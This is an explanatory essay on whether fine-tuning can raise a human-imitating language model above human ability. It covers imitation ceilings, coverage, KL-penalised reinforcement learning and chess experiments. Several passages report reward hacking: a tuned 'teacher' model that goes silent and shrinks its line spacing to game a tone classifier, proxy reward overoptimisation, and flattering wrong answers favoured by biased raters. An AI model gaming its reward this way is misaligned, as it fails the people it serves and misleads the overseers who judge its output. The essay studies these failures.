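# Whether fine-tuning can change the character of a human-imitating model without lifting it above the human level

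## What the imitation ceiling is and what fine-tuning is meant to change

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given the text before it. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pre-training, they train the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text that, until recently, came mostly from people. This produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model so that it follows instructions, gives answers that human raters prefer, shows a chosen personality or solves problems whose answers a program can check. All of these adjustments count as fine-tuning.

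Pre-training rewards a model only for reproducing human writing, so some researchers argue that a base model can do no better than the people it imitates. This claimed limit is called the imitation ceiling. Fine-tuning might raise it, or might only change which human-like response the model gives.

### One model, many writers

At each position in a document, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Truth and usefulness affect the loss only as far as they help the network predict that token. For example, according to an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the pre-trained version of GPT-3 may respond to a question asking for the capital of France with "(2 points)", because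 the question looks like a line from an exam paper.

Predicting text well still requires substantial abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs something that functions as a method of multiplication. To continue a story in which David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he is after the same job, it needs some model of what David wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use both examples to argue that pre-training produces a network able to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, fictional machines and the assistant that users talk to.

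A human-imitating model imitates a group of people rather than one person. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the members of such a group as having different skills and different blind spots. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence, which hardly any of the people who wrote its training text could do. Any claim about a ceiling therefore has to specify whose level sets it.

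### The ceiling argument

Suppose people answer a certain question correctly 70% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 30%. A model that matches them exactly has an average loss of about 0.61. A better-informed model that answers correctly 95% of the time has a loss of about 0.93, so training would push it back towards the first. A model scored only on matching people gains nothing by surpassing them, and its loss rises wherever the improvement shows in its answers.

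Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a proof, and they gave the learner every advantage: unlimited data and freedom to fit any function at all. Let *k* experts label the data, each equally likely to answer any given input, and write *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) for the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to input *x*. The function with the lowest loss is then the plain average of the experts:

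*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

Expected score is linear in the answer probabilities, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their expected scores. If three clerks get 60%, 70% and 80% of their forms right, a perfect imitator of all three gets 70% right. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the perfect imitator's expected score is never higher than the best expert's.

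The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than the slogan. It applies only to a model that samples answers at exactly the frequencies it learned. Sampling at low temperature, which favours the most likely answers, acts like a majority vote among the experts, and Zhang and colleagues show that it can outperform every individual expert when their errors differ. The proof also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, whereas lawyers write more about law than other people do. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption and also consider questions that no expert in the data has answered but that a model might answer by combining what several of them wrote.

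Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four standards for "human level", each an error for the machine to match or beat: the average person's error, the error of the average of everyone's answers, the error of the best single person, and the error when the best person for each question answers it. He thinks imitation can easily meet the first three, by cancelling noise and pooling specialists, but that the fourth is much harder. Meeting it would require interpolating soundly between what different people know, making better assumptions about patterns in the world, or using knowledge that people apply but can't state. In 2023 he found no clear-cut case of a language model meeting the fourth standard through imitation.

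Other critics deny that imitation is the right description. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text is harder than being a human. This may well be true, but it is more relevant to what the network has to contain than to what it outputs. Cunningham's own hypothetical illustrates the difference. Suppose a model has extracted from old astronomical records a regularity that no astronomer noticed. If asked where Venus will be in June, it should answer as an astronomer of the time would, errors included, but if given the opening words of a June observation to complete, it might get the position right. If base models have such abilities, fine-tuning could bring them out, and the ceiling would hold only for the raw output.

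The LessWrong post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No* raises the further objection that training text also records the output of processes better than any person, such as chess engines. One reply in the discussion was that the hard part is picking out which recorded behaviour is worth copying, and that this takes some additional signal.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two well-known researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), defend the imitation ceiling as a practical forecast, not a proven limit. They argue that imitation is enough for competence at many tasks but, on its own, probably not for superhuman performance on the important ones, because new theorems and technologies are by definition absent from the existing record. They propose training systems on the results of their own actions in the world.

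### A second limit: coverage

People often confuse the imitation ceiling with a different limit, the base model's coverage. Coverage is how much probability the model gives to good answers, and it determines whether a feasible number of samples will include one. A particular model may give almost no probability to a good answer that is well within human ability.

The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability *p*, then

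pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Sharpening is training that raises the probability of good answers the model could already give, often while reducing variety. If a correct answer appears in 1% of a model's samples, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is about 9.6%, and pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For an answer that appears once in ten thousand samples, pass@100 is only about 1%. If fine-tuning raises pass@1 on the first problem from 1% to 63%, a user who reads one answer sees a much better model, but someone with a reliable checker could have had the same success rate by drawing a hundred samples from the base model.

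Averages over a test set can mislead here. If a model solves each of ten problems 1% of the time, its average pass@1 is 1%. The average is also 1% if it solves one of the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other nine. But the average pass@100 is about 63% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the notion an exact form. Let π be a source of answers and π̂ the model. Their coverage profile is

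Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(*y*|*x*) / π̂(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N* ], with *y* drawn from π

In words, it is the share of the source's answers to which the model gives at most 1/*N* of the probability that the source gives them, so a smaller share means better coverage. When the source answers well and this share is small, sampling the model on the order of *N* times and keeping the best answer does nearly as well as the source. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this procedure to work. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse while the overall fit to the data kept improving, so a closer imitator is not always a better starting point for fine-tuning.

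An experiment at the University of Washington separates the limit set by human ability from the limit set by what a model already produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several open models for producing the box-of-chocolates line from *Forrest Gump*, with no credit for near misses. Qwen2-7B produced the line in 3.52% of samples before this training and in 99.9% after it. Qwen3-8B, a newer and slightly larger model, produced it in none of 10,000 samples before training and none after. Many people can recite the line, so the limit of human ability did not cause the failure. Qwen3-8B failed because it never produced the line and so never received a reward to learn from.

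The same experiment shows that fine-tuning can sometimes succeed despite low coverage. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and reached only 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues then scored each output by how few edits separated it from the quotation, and the success rate rose to nearly 50%. This is evidence that graded feedback can lead a model to behaviour it almost never showed before. But the designer of such a score must already have the answer, which is missing when the aim is to go beyond what people know.

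The table compares the two limits, defining human level as the level of the best single person working unaided. The examples are illustrations, not test results.

| | Up to human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside base coverage** | A polite email apologising for a late parcel | A pub-quiz sheet with every answer right, from opera to cricket to organic chemistry |
| **Beyond base coverage** | A restaurant's house recipe that nobody ever put online | The shortest possible route for a delivery van with 200 stops |

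The quiz sheet belongs on the right because no single contestant knows every answer, although someone knows each one. Cunningham's fourth standard would move it to the left. The recipe is easy for anyone in the kitchen but impossible for the model, and adding a single document to the training data would fix that. Only the van's route requires getting past both limits at once.

### Character and ability

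Character here means the stable manner, traits and values that a model's responses express, such as whether it is warm or curt, how readily it admits doubt, and what it refuses to do. Ability means which problems it can get right. A model's manner can vary without changing whether its answer is correct. For example, it can answer that 347 times 28 is 9,716 with or without an encouraging remark.

Character and ability are hard to separate in practice, because a model that simulates people also simulates their competence. A model imitating a struggling schoolchild should sometimes get multiplication wrong. Having it imitate a careful bookkeeper instead would raise its score without teaching it any new arithmetic. Elicitation means making an ability the model already has easier to obtain. Much of the disagreement about fine-tuning is about how much of its benefit is elicitation, which can't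 be determined from a higher test score alone.

Marks and colleagues think that post-training refines one persona, the assistant, including its sense of humour, preferences, beliefs and goals, and that the network is still simulating characters afterwards. They say they are unsure how fully this explains the assistant's behaviour.

### What each kind of tuning trains on

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses, which people or stronger models write. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pre-training. CSET's explainer concludes that such training can teach a model to mimic human performance but not to exceed it, which is the ceiling argument again, with the same gaps. Cunningham adds that the tuned model gives extra weight to a small set of paid writers, most of them not experts, and may make less use of what specialists wrote in the original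 corpus.

In preference tuning, raters compare two or more responses to a prompt and choose the best. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices, and then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. In an early case, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four samples. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of a story's continuation. Summarising took 60,000, and the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. OpenAI had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy.

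Silver and Sutton argue that human raters impose a second ceiling, because a system cannot find a better strategy if its raters fail to appreciate it. They are right that a human limit remains, but preference tuning shifts it to what people can recognise as good, which often includes work they could not produce themselves. Someone who dances badly, for example, can still tell a good dancer from a bad one.

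Character training is meant to give a model chosen traits and values. The training data can be conversations in which the assistant already behaves as the developer wishes. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as CSET describes it, the model criticises and revises its own responses to provocative prompts, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then ranks further responses according to written instructions, and the rankings are used as a reward. Training on plain statements about an assistant can also change behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no demonstrations. Training of this kind targets how a model behaves and expresses itself. It includes little that could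 teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, although it might change how often the model uses the abilities it already has.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems and a program that verifies solutions, but no worked solutions. The program scores each of the model's attempts, commonly 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward does not depend on human performance, so the level of the people imitated does not limit it. Coverage still matters, as the film quotation showed. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker.

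Activation steering is a useful comparison because it involves no training. Researchers add a direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it runs, and leave its weights unchanged. Marks and colleagues report work from 2024 in which adding features associated with sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm produced the corresponding behaviour in the assistant. The same features were active on passages where humans showed those traits. If steering can reproduce a change made by fine-tuning, the network probably already had the capacity for it before fine-tuning.

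### Recent base models are not pure imitators of people

The ceiling argument concerns models trained on what people wrote, and many current base models no longer fit that description. Developers now often add a stage called midtraining between pre-training and post-training, which keeps the next-token objective but uses selected data. The report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an openly documented model family, lists the contents of its 100-billion-token midtraining mix. Instruction data from the Flan collection make up 5.0% of the mix, and the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set makes up another 1.1%. The mix also includes several sets of synthetic reasoning traces, some from Google's Gemini and 1.87% from QwQ, a reasoning model by the makers of Qwen. The developers call the model a base model after this stage.

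Other reports describe larger amounts of such data. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), about 80% of the 1,150 billion midtraining tokens are synthetic. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training on 17 trillion tokens of mixed curated web text and synthetic text. For coding models, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists four recent systems, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose midtraining used hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agentic data (records of software carrying out tasks step by step).

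*It's All Training* (2026) applies this to the entire pre-training corpus of a small model, using only synthetic text with instruction following and answer formats written into it. Two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on educational web documents, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until after post-training. Even then, they scored 16 to 17 points lower than the synthetic-data model on multiple-choice questions.

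This complicates the evidence. If a recent base model follows instructions or reasons well, the reason may be instruction-like text in its corpus rather than the imitation of people, so comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of tuning. And if the corpus contains the output of systems that had already been through reinforcement learning, the model is partly imitating their level of ability rather than that of people. Cleaner tests come from models whose training data contain only human behaviour, such as the chess networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on games between people.

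## What theory says fine-tuning can and cannot do

Preference tuning and some reinforcement learning on checkable answers share a mathematical objective, which is to raise the model's average reward without moving the model too far from where it started. The exact solution shows that fine-tuning could in principle turn a model's rarest answer into its usual one. In practice, that answer first has to turn up in training and be judged better than the others.

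### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write π₀(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π(*y*|*x*) for the tuned model's probability, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with *y* drawn from π

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model puts more probability on answers that the starting model rarely gives. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a small β allows large changes.

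To find the best π, define

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r* = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log *Z*. If we put this in place of the reward in *J*, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

*J*(π) = β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so *J* is highest when π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result is well known.

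The formula is easier to read as a statement about odds. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt,

π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*) = π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

So only differences in reward matter, and two answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to aim at the same optimum without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They assume, as most preference tuning does, that the chance of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Because it uses only a difference of rewards, log *Z* drops out, and β log(π/π₀) can stand in for each reward. For a pair in which the rater preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, the training loss is then

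−log σ( β log[π(*y*₁|*x*)/π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*)/π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

Lowering this loss makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one. Given enough data, and raters who behave as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the method has the same target as reward maximisation under a KL penalty, though in practice the two can produce different models. In both methods, π₀ is usually a model that has already been instruction-tuned, so the penalty measures distance from that model, not from the raw imitator.

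Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A perfect imitator repeats it half the time. With β = 0.5 and a reward one point higher for the truth, the formula lowers the probability of the false answer to about 12%. Fine-tuning here elicits a true answer that the model already gave half the time.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an update of beliefs. The starting model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. In the simplest case, a ban on swearing, the update removes every text that contains a swear word and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. They point out that without the KL penalty, the best model under the objective would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even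 if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want. They call their account preliminary, and it leaves some regularities unexplained, such as the finding in one preference-tuning project that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### A worked example

On the Bayesian reading, fine-tuning only reweights what the starting model already offers, but this can still change the model's output a lot. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with the probabilities and rewards below.

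| Answer | Reward | Base model | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 54.8% | 0.002% |
| Expert | 1 | 9.99% | 44.9% | 4.3% |
| Better than expert | 2 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 95.7% |

At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the three base probabilities by 1, e² (about 7.4) and e⁴ (about 55). Dividing each result by their sum gives the fourth column. Most of the shifted probability goes to the expert answer, and the best answer remains rare. At β = 0.1, the multipliers are 1, about 22,000 and about 485 million, and the answer that appeared once in ten thousand samples becomes the usual one. The KL divergence is then about 8.7 nats, which averages less than 0.02 nats per token over a 500-token answer, so the tuned model could look very close to the base model at almost every step.

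The imitation ceiling therefore doesn't carry over from a base model to its tuned version. Fine-tuning can turn a model that copies people perfectly, including the one person in ten thousand who gets a question right, into one that gets it right nearly every time, provided the reward ranks the better answer above the expert one.

The same formula also separates character from ability to some extent. Suppose a base model answers carefully 20% of the time and carelessly otherwise, and is right 80% of the time when careful and 50% when careless. Its overall accuracy is 56%. If fine-tuning rewards the careful manner by one point at β = 0.5 and ignores correctness, careful answers rise to about 65% of the total and accuracy rises to about 69%. However strong the reward, accuracy can't pass 80%, because the formula doesn't change the share of careful answers that are right. On this idealised account,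 a tuning target that concerns only manner can raise a model's accuracy at most to that of its most accurate manner.

### Finding the rare answer

The calculation in the table assumes that the trainer can see every answer and its reward. In real training, the trainer sees only the answers that the model produces. The best answer in the table has a probability of 0.0001, so 1,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 samples for this one prompt.

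Many reinforcement-learning methods for language models, such as the widely used GRPO, sample a small group of attempts at each prompt and reward each attempt by how it compares with the others in its group. With groups of eight, the best answer would turn up in about one group in 1,250. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action once training has included enough groups in which that action succeeded. The required number can be calculated before training starts, and it held across learning rates, optimisers, GRPO variants and model sizes.

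People sometimes put this limit by saying that fine-tuning cannot produce an answer to which the base model gives zero probability. This is true of the formula, since zero times anything is zero, but it is the wrong test for a language model. A network turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token some probability above zero. As *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out, every finite answer that the generation rules permit is therefore possible in the strict sense, including a flawless proof of an open conjecture. Many correct answers are nevertheless too improbable for anyone to see. If a model gives each token of a particular 200-token proof a 90% chance, the whole proof has a probability of about 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. (Other wordings of the proof would count too, so its real chances are somewhat better.)

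Coverage is a more useful test, but it can also be hard to settle. The Qwen3-8B model that never produced the *Forrest Gump* quotation in 10,000 attempts could still have had up to about a 0.03% chance per attempt, by the usual 95% confidence bound. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise treats "unsupported" as relative to the base model, the budget and the training process. New data can make an unreachable answer reachable. Clay and colleagues showed this with a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With reinforcement learning alone, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed near 10% on the problem. After they fine-tuned it on the correct derivation, the same reinforcement learning raised it to about 85%.

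### What the coverage theorems prove

Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest way to use a reward because it needs no training. It draws *n* answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most *n* times its base probability. Best-of-1,000 can therefore raise a probability of 0.01% to at most 10%.

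A bound on how far the procedure can move from the base model follows from the same fact. No answer's probability grows by more than a factor of *n*, so the KL divergence is at most log *n*. A tighter expression, often quoted as if it were exact, is

KL(best-of-*n* ‖ π₀) ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this is an upper bound and that the true value can be lower. For *n* = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats. In the three-answer example, best-of-1,000 would return the expert answer about 90% of the time and the better one about 10%, and the true divergence is only 2.6 nats. Reaching the full divergence of 8.7 nats would take an *n* of at least about 17,000.

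Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-*N* falls short of a good source of answers by an amount proportional to their coverage profile, Cov_N. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". They also prove that next-token prediction tends to give a model good coverage of its own training data, and that coverage can improve faster than the average loss does. But this guarantee extends only to what the data contain. If correct answers to a kind of question make up a tenth of what people write about it, a well-trained imitator will produce them often enough to find. If nobody has written a correct answer, the theorem guarantees nothing, and any coverage has to come from the network combining what it learned elsewhere.

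A model can also judge its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies sharpening in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole answer. This process cannot add information the model lacks, but it can make information the model already has easier to extract. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 complete answers often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a method that only samples from the model and reads off probabilities needs at least a number of samples proportional to the average of 1/π₀(*y*\*|*x*), where π₀(*y*\*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to *y*\*, its most probable answer to prompt *x*.

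Self-sharpening helps when the most probable answer is a good one, much as majority voting does. It won't bring out a brilliant answer to which the model gives a low probability. If we use log π₀ as the reward in the three-answer example, with β = 1, the formula squares each base probability and rescales. The ordinary answer rises from 90% to 98.8%, and the best one falls from one in ten thousand to about one in eighty million. Raising the best answer's probability requires a reward that tracks the quality of answers better than the model's own confidence does.

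Suppose such a reward exists. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs of learning from it: how many answers someone must score, and how many the model must generate. They assume that a limited number of known features of an answer determine how the best tuned model differs from the base model. A learner that explores deliberately can then work out what earns reward from a modest number of scores, even if the base model almost never gives a good answer. Generating one is another matter. For any algorithm in their framework, the number of samples drawn from the model is at least of the order of

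min{ *C*, exp(*R*/β) }

where *C* is the largest factor by which the optimum raises any answer's probability and *R* is the maximum reward. In the three-answer example *C* is about 33 at β = 0.5 and about 9,600 at β = 0.1, so the ambitious setting costs hundreds of times more computation. A chess player is in a similar position: she may know exactly what checkmate is and still not find the moves that lead to it.

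*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result about scoring as well. It proves that when the reward depends only on the outcome, any post-training algorithm may, in the worst case, need exponentially many scored answers to improve significantly on the base model. The number stays manageable if the base model already gives correct answers a non-trivial probability. The two papers start from different assumptions, so their results needn't conflict, and a worst case doesn't predict what happens on ordinary problems, which often have structure that helps. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that exploring an answer step by step requires coverage only of single tokens, not of whole answers. The model is very unlikely to produce the whole 200-token proof in one attempt, but it can easily find each token if something can confirm the steps along the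 way.

### What the formula leaves out

The optimum π\* treats every prompt separately, so rewarding a good answer to one question has no effect on any other. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes one rewarded answer more likely also changes answers to prompts that never appeared in training. These changes can help or harm. Counting rewarded samples on a given question can therefore underestimate the effect of training on that question.

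*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives an example from a small artificial task. One operation rotates a five-digit string by one place, and the other adds three to its first digit, dropping any carry. Qu trained three small models on each operation alone, never on the two mixed, and tested them on sequences of two to four steps that used both. All three performed the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on other mixed problems, two of the models stayed at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 47.6% on the first attempt, averaged over three runs.

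Qu's training logs explain most of the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Training reinforced those rare successes, and the resulting changes carried over to test problems that Gemma had never solved. Learning did need some success to start from, as the coverage theorems state, but that success didn't have to occur on the problem the model later solved. The task is a toy, and the composed procedure is trivial for a person, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers beyond human ability. It does show that an answer never sampled on one prompt during training can still become common there if training rewards the same method on related prompts, a possibility that the three-answer table leaves out.

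### Recognising better work than one can produce

The discussion so far has taken the reward as given. In preference tuning, the reward comes from people, so tuning is limited by what they can recognise as good, which often exceeds what they can produce. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparing two responses is often easier than getting an expert to write one. Huang and colleagues connect this gap to computational complexity, because for many problems, such as sudoku, checking a proposed solution is believed to be far easier than finding one.

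The judges also don't have to be very reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 70% of raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, the optimum multiplies the odds of *a* to *b* by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 4,800. The tuned model will therefore almost always give the better answer even if individual raters are wrong nearly a third of the time, provided the base model gave it occasionally. Raters do disagree often; Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two early projects.

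But the same arithmetic that corrects for raters' random mistakes also magnifies their shared biases. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt correct one. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by more than seven. Adding more raters averages out random mistakes but not a shared preference for confident prose or compliments. The reward model also introduces errors, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model trained against it can learn to exploit them.

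In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this with two artificial judges. One stood in for the true reward, and the other was a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base model's usual answers. They optimised a model for the proxy. As the tuned model moved away from the base, the true reward first rose and then fell. A KL penalty is supposed to prevent such failures, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that these penalties often have much the same effect as stopping training early. They yield more proxy reward at the same distance from the base model, but no more true reward.

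The limit therefore depends on who or what judges the model's output. Human raters can train a model to produce better work than they could themselves when they can recognize quality by inspection, as with a joke or a working spreadsheet. They are a poor guide when flaws are hidden or take expertise to spot. Charm has no effect on a program that checks formal proofs, which is why Foster and colleagues mention such a program as an example of superhuman feedback. But it can check only work written in a form it accepts.

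### Why closeness to an imitator is a weak guarantee

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty tying a tuned model to an imitator of people only loosely keeps it human-like, because an imitator trained on limited data can't rule out everything people would never do. Suppose a teacher would never answer a pupil with silence. A model trained on a few thousand of her lessons should still give silence a small probability, especially in situations unlike any in those lessons. Reinforcement learning can then increase that probability. The resulting model is close to the imitator but may be infinitely far from the teacher in KL divergence.

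Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to simpler ones. After any event without precedent in the imitator's data, some policy gets almost the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator, even if people would never behave that way. How close it stays depends mainly on how briefly one can describe the event and the reward. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

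Cohen and colleagues then tested this on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained one copy to play a teacher talking to a student, played by the unmodified base model, and rewarded the teacher when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. They capped the total KL divergence from the base model at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program scored as neutral. Each neutral reply earned half the maximum reward, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats it did much the same, less consistently. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat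 teacher's in 85%.

The tuned model used most of its divergence budget in switching to empty replies. After a few of them, the base model also predicted more, so continuing added almost no divergence. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence, because the divergence per token can look reassuringly small. They also doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (roughly e¹⁰) has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. If that is right, the tuned model was further from human behaviour than its distance from the imitator suggested.

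Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the silent-teacher experiment confirms only parts of their argument, and their theorem is about an ideal reasoner that nobody could build. They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and that asks for help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at scale, and the researchers accept that keeping it so close to human behaviour could also hold back superhuman performance.

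A KL budget large enough to let a model surpass people is also large enough to let it become strange and useless, and only the quality of the reward determines which happens. Making the rarest answer in the table the usual one took 8.7 nats, fewer than the 10 that produced a mostly silent teacher.

### What an imitator of many people might have learned

How much rewarding a model on a few prompts changes its behavior on others depends on what it learned in order to imitate so many writers. Contributors to the forum LessWrong have listed several possibilities. They label the list speculation, say they spent less than an hour on it, and expect each idea to be wrong in detail. The list is still useful because its ideas lead to different predictions about fine-tuning.

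One possibility is that the network contains something like a separate model of each person or subculture, infers who probably wrote the prompt, and runs that person's model. Such a network could still beat any individual on a broad quiz, since it would answer questions about water like a hydrologist, to use Cunningham's example. But fine-tuning would do little more than choose a slightly different person. A question that needs both a hydrologist and a medieval historian would get an answer from one or the other, or from a blend that still sounds like a typical human.

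Another possibility is that the network represents human types as a continuous space. It places the writer at a point in this space, and that point determines what the writer believes, knows and can do. Fine-tuning could then produce personalities that no real person has by moving to an unoccupied point, but it would not easily produce superhuman ability, because each point switches on some knowledge and suppresses the rest.

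The most consequential possibility is that the network has one general reasoner that knows more than any single person, and uses it to work out what a particular writer would say. To imitate a poor historian, it would draw on good history and then predict her mistakes. Fine-tuning might then only need to change the network's description of the writer to someone who knows everything the network knows and reasons well. The network would learn this small change from a modest number of rewarded answers, and its answers would improve across many subjects. Some could be better than anything in the training data.

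The persona selection model is compatible with both of the last two possibilities, because it leaves open how much of the network's knowledge the simulated assistant can use. One could distinguish them by tuning a model towards expert answers in a few subjects and then asking it questions that require combining knowledge from two other subjects. If the network has a shared reasoner, the tuned model should start combining that knowledge correctly. If each position in a space of types carries its own fixed set of abilities, the tuned model should sound more like an expert but make much the same mistakes as before.

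## Game-playing models trained on human play

Games are the clearest test of whether a model trained to imitate people is limited to their level. Online chess sites publish the moves of vast numbers of games between people, so a model can learn from purely human data, and a rating then measures how well it plays. On the usual scales, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Researchers can fine-tune the model and use its rating to check whether it became stronger or only different.

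Data from the highest-rated players need some care. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that accounts run by chess engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 76% to 98% of the unfiltered data at ratings above 3000 on Lichess, a free chess site. Such accounts supplied almost none of the data at club level.

### Outplaying the players in the data

After their ceiling proof, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The full set contains about a billion games, but each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the games as plain text, without the rules, a view of the board or any player's rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at weakened settings.

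The deciding factor was the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. A lower temperature *T* raises every move's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of players in some position will find the sound move and the other 60% will split evenly among four blunders. It then plays the sound move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 64% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero, because the sound move is the most common choice.

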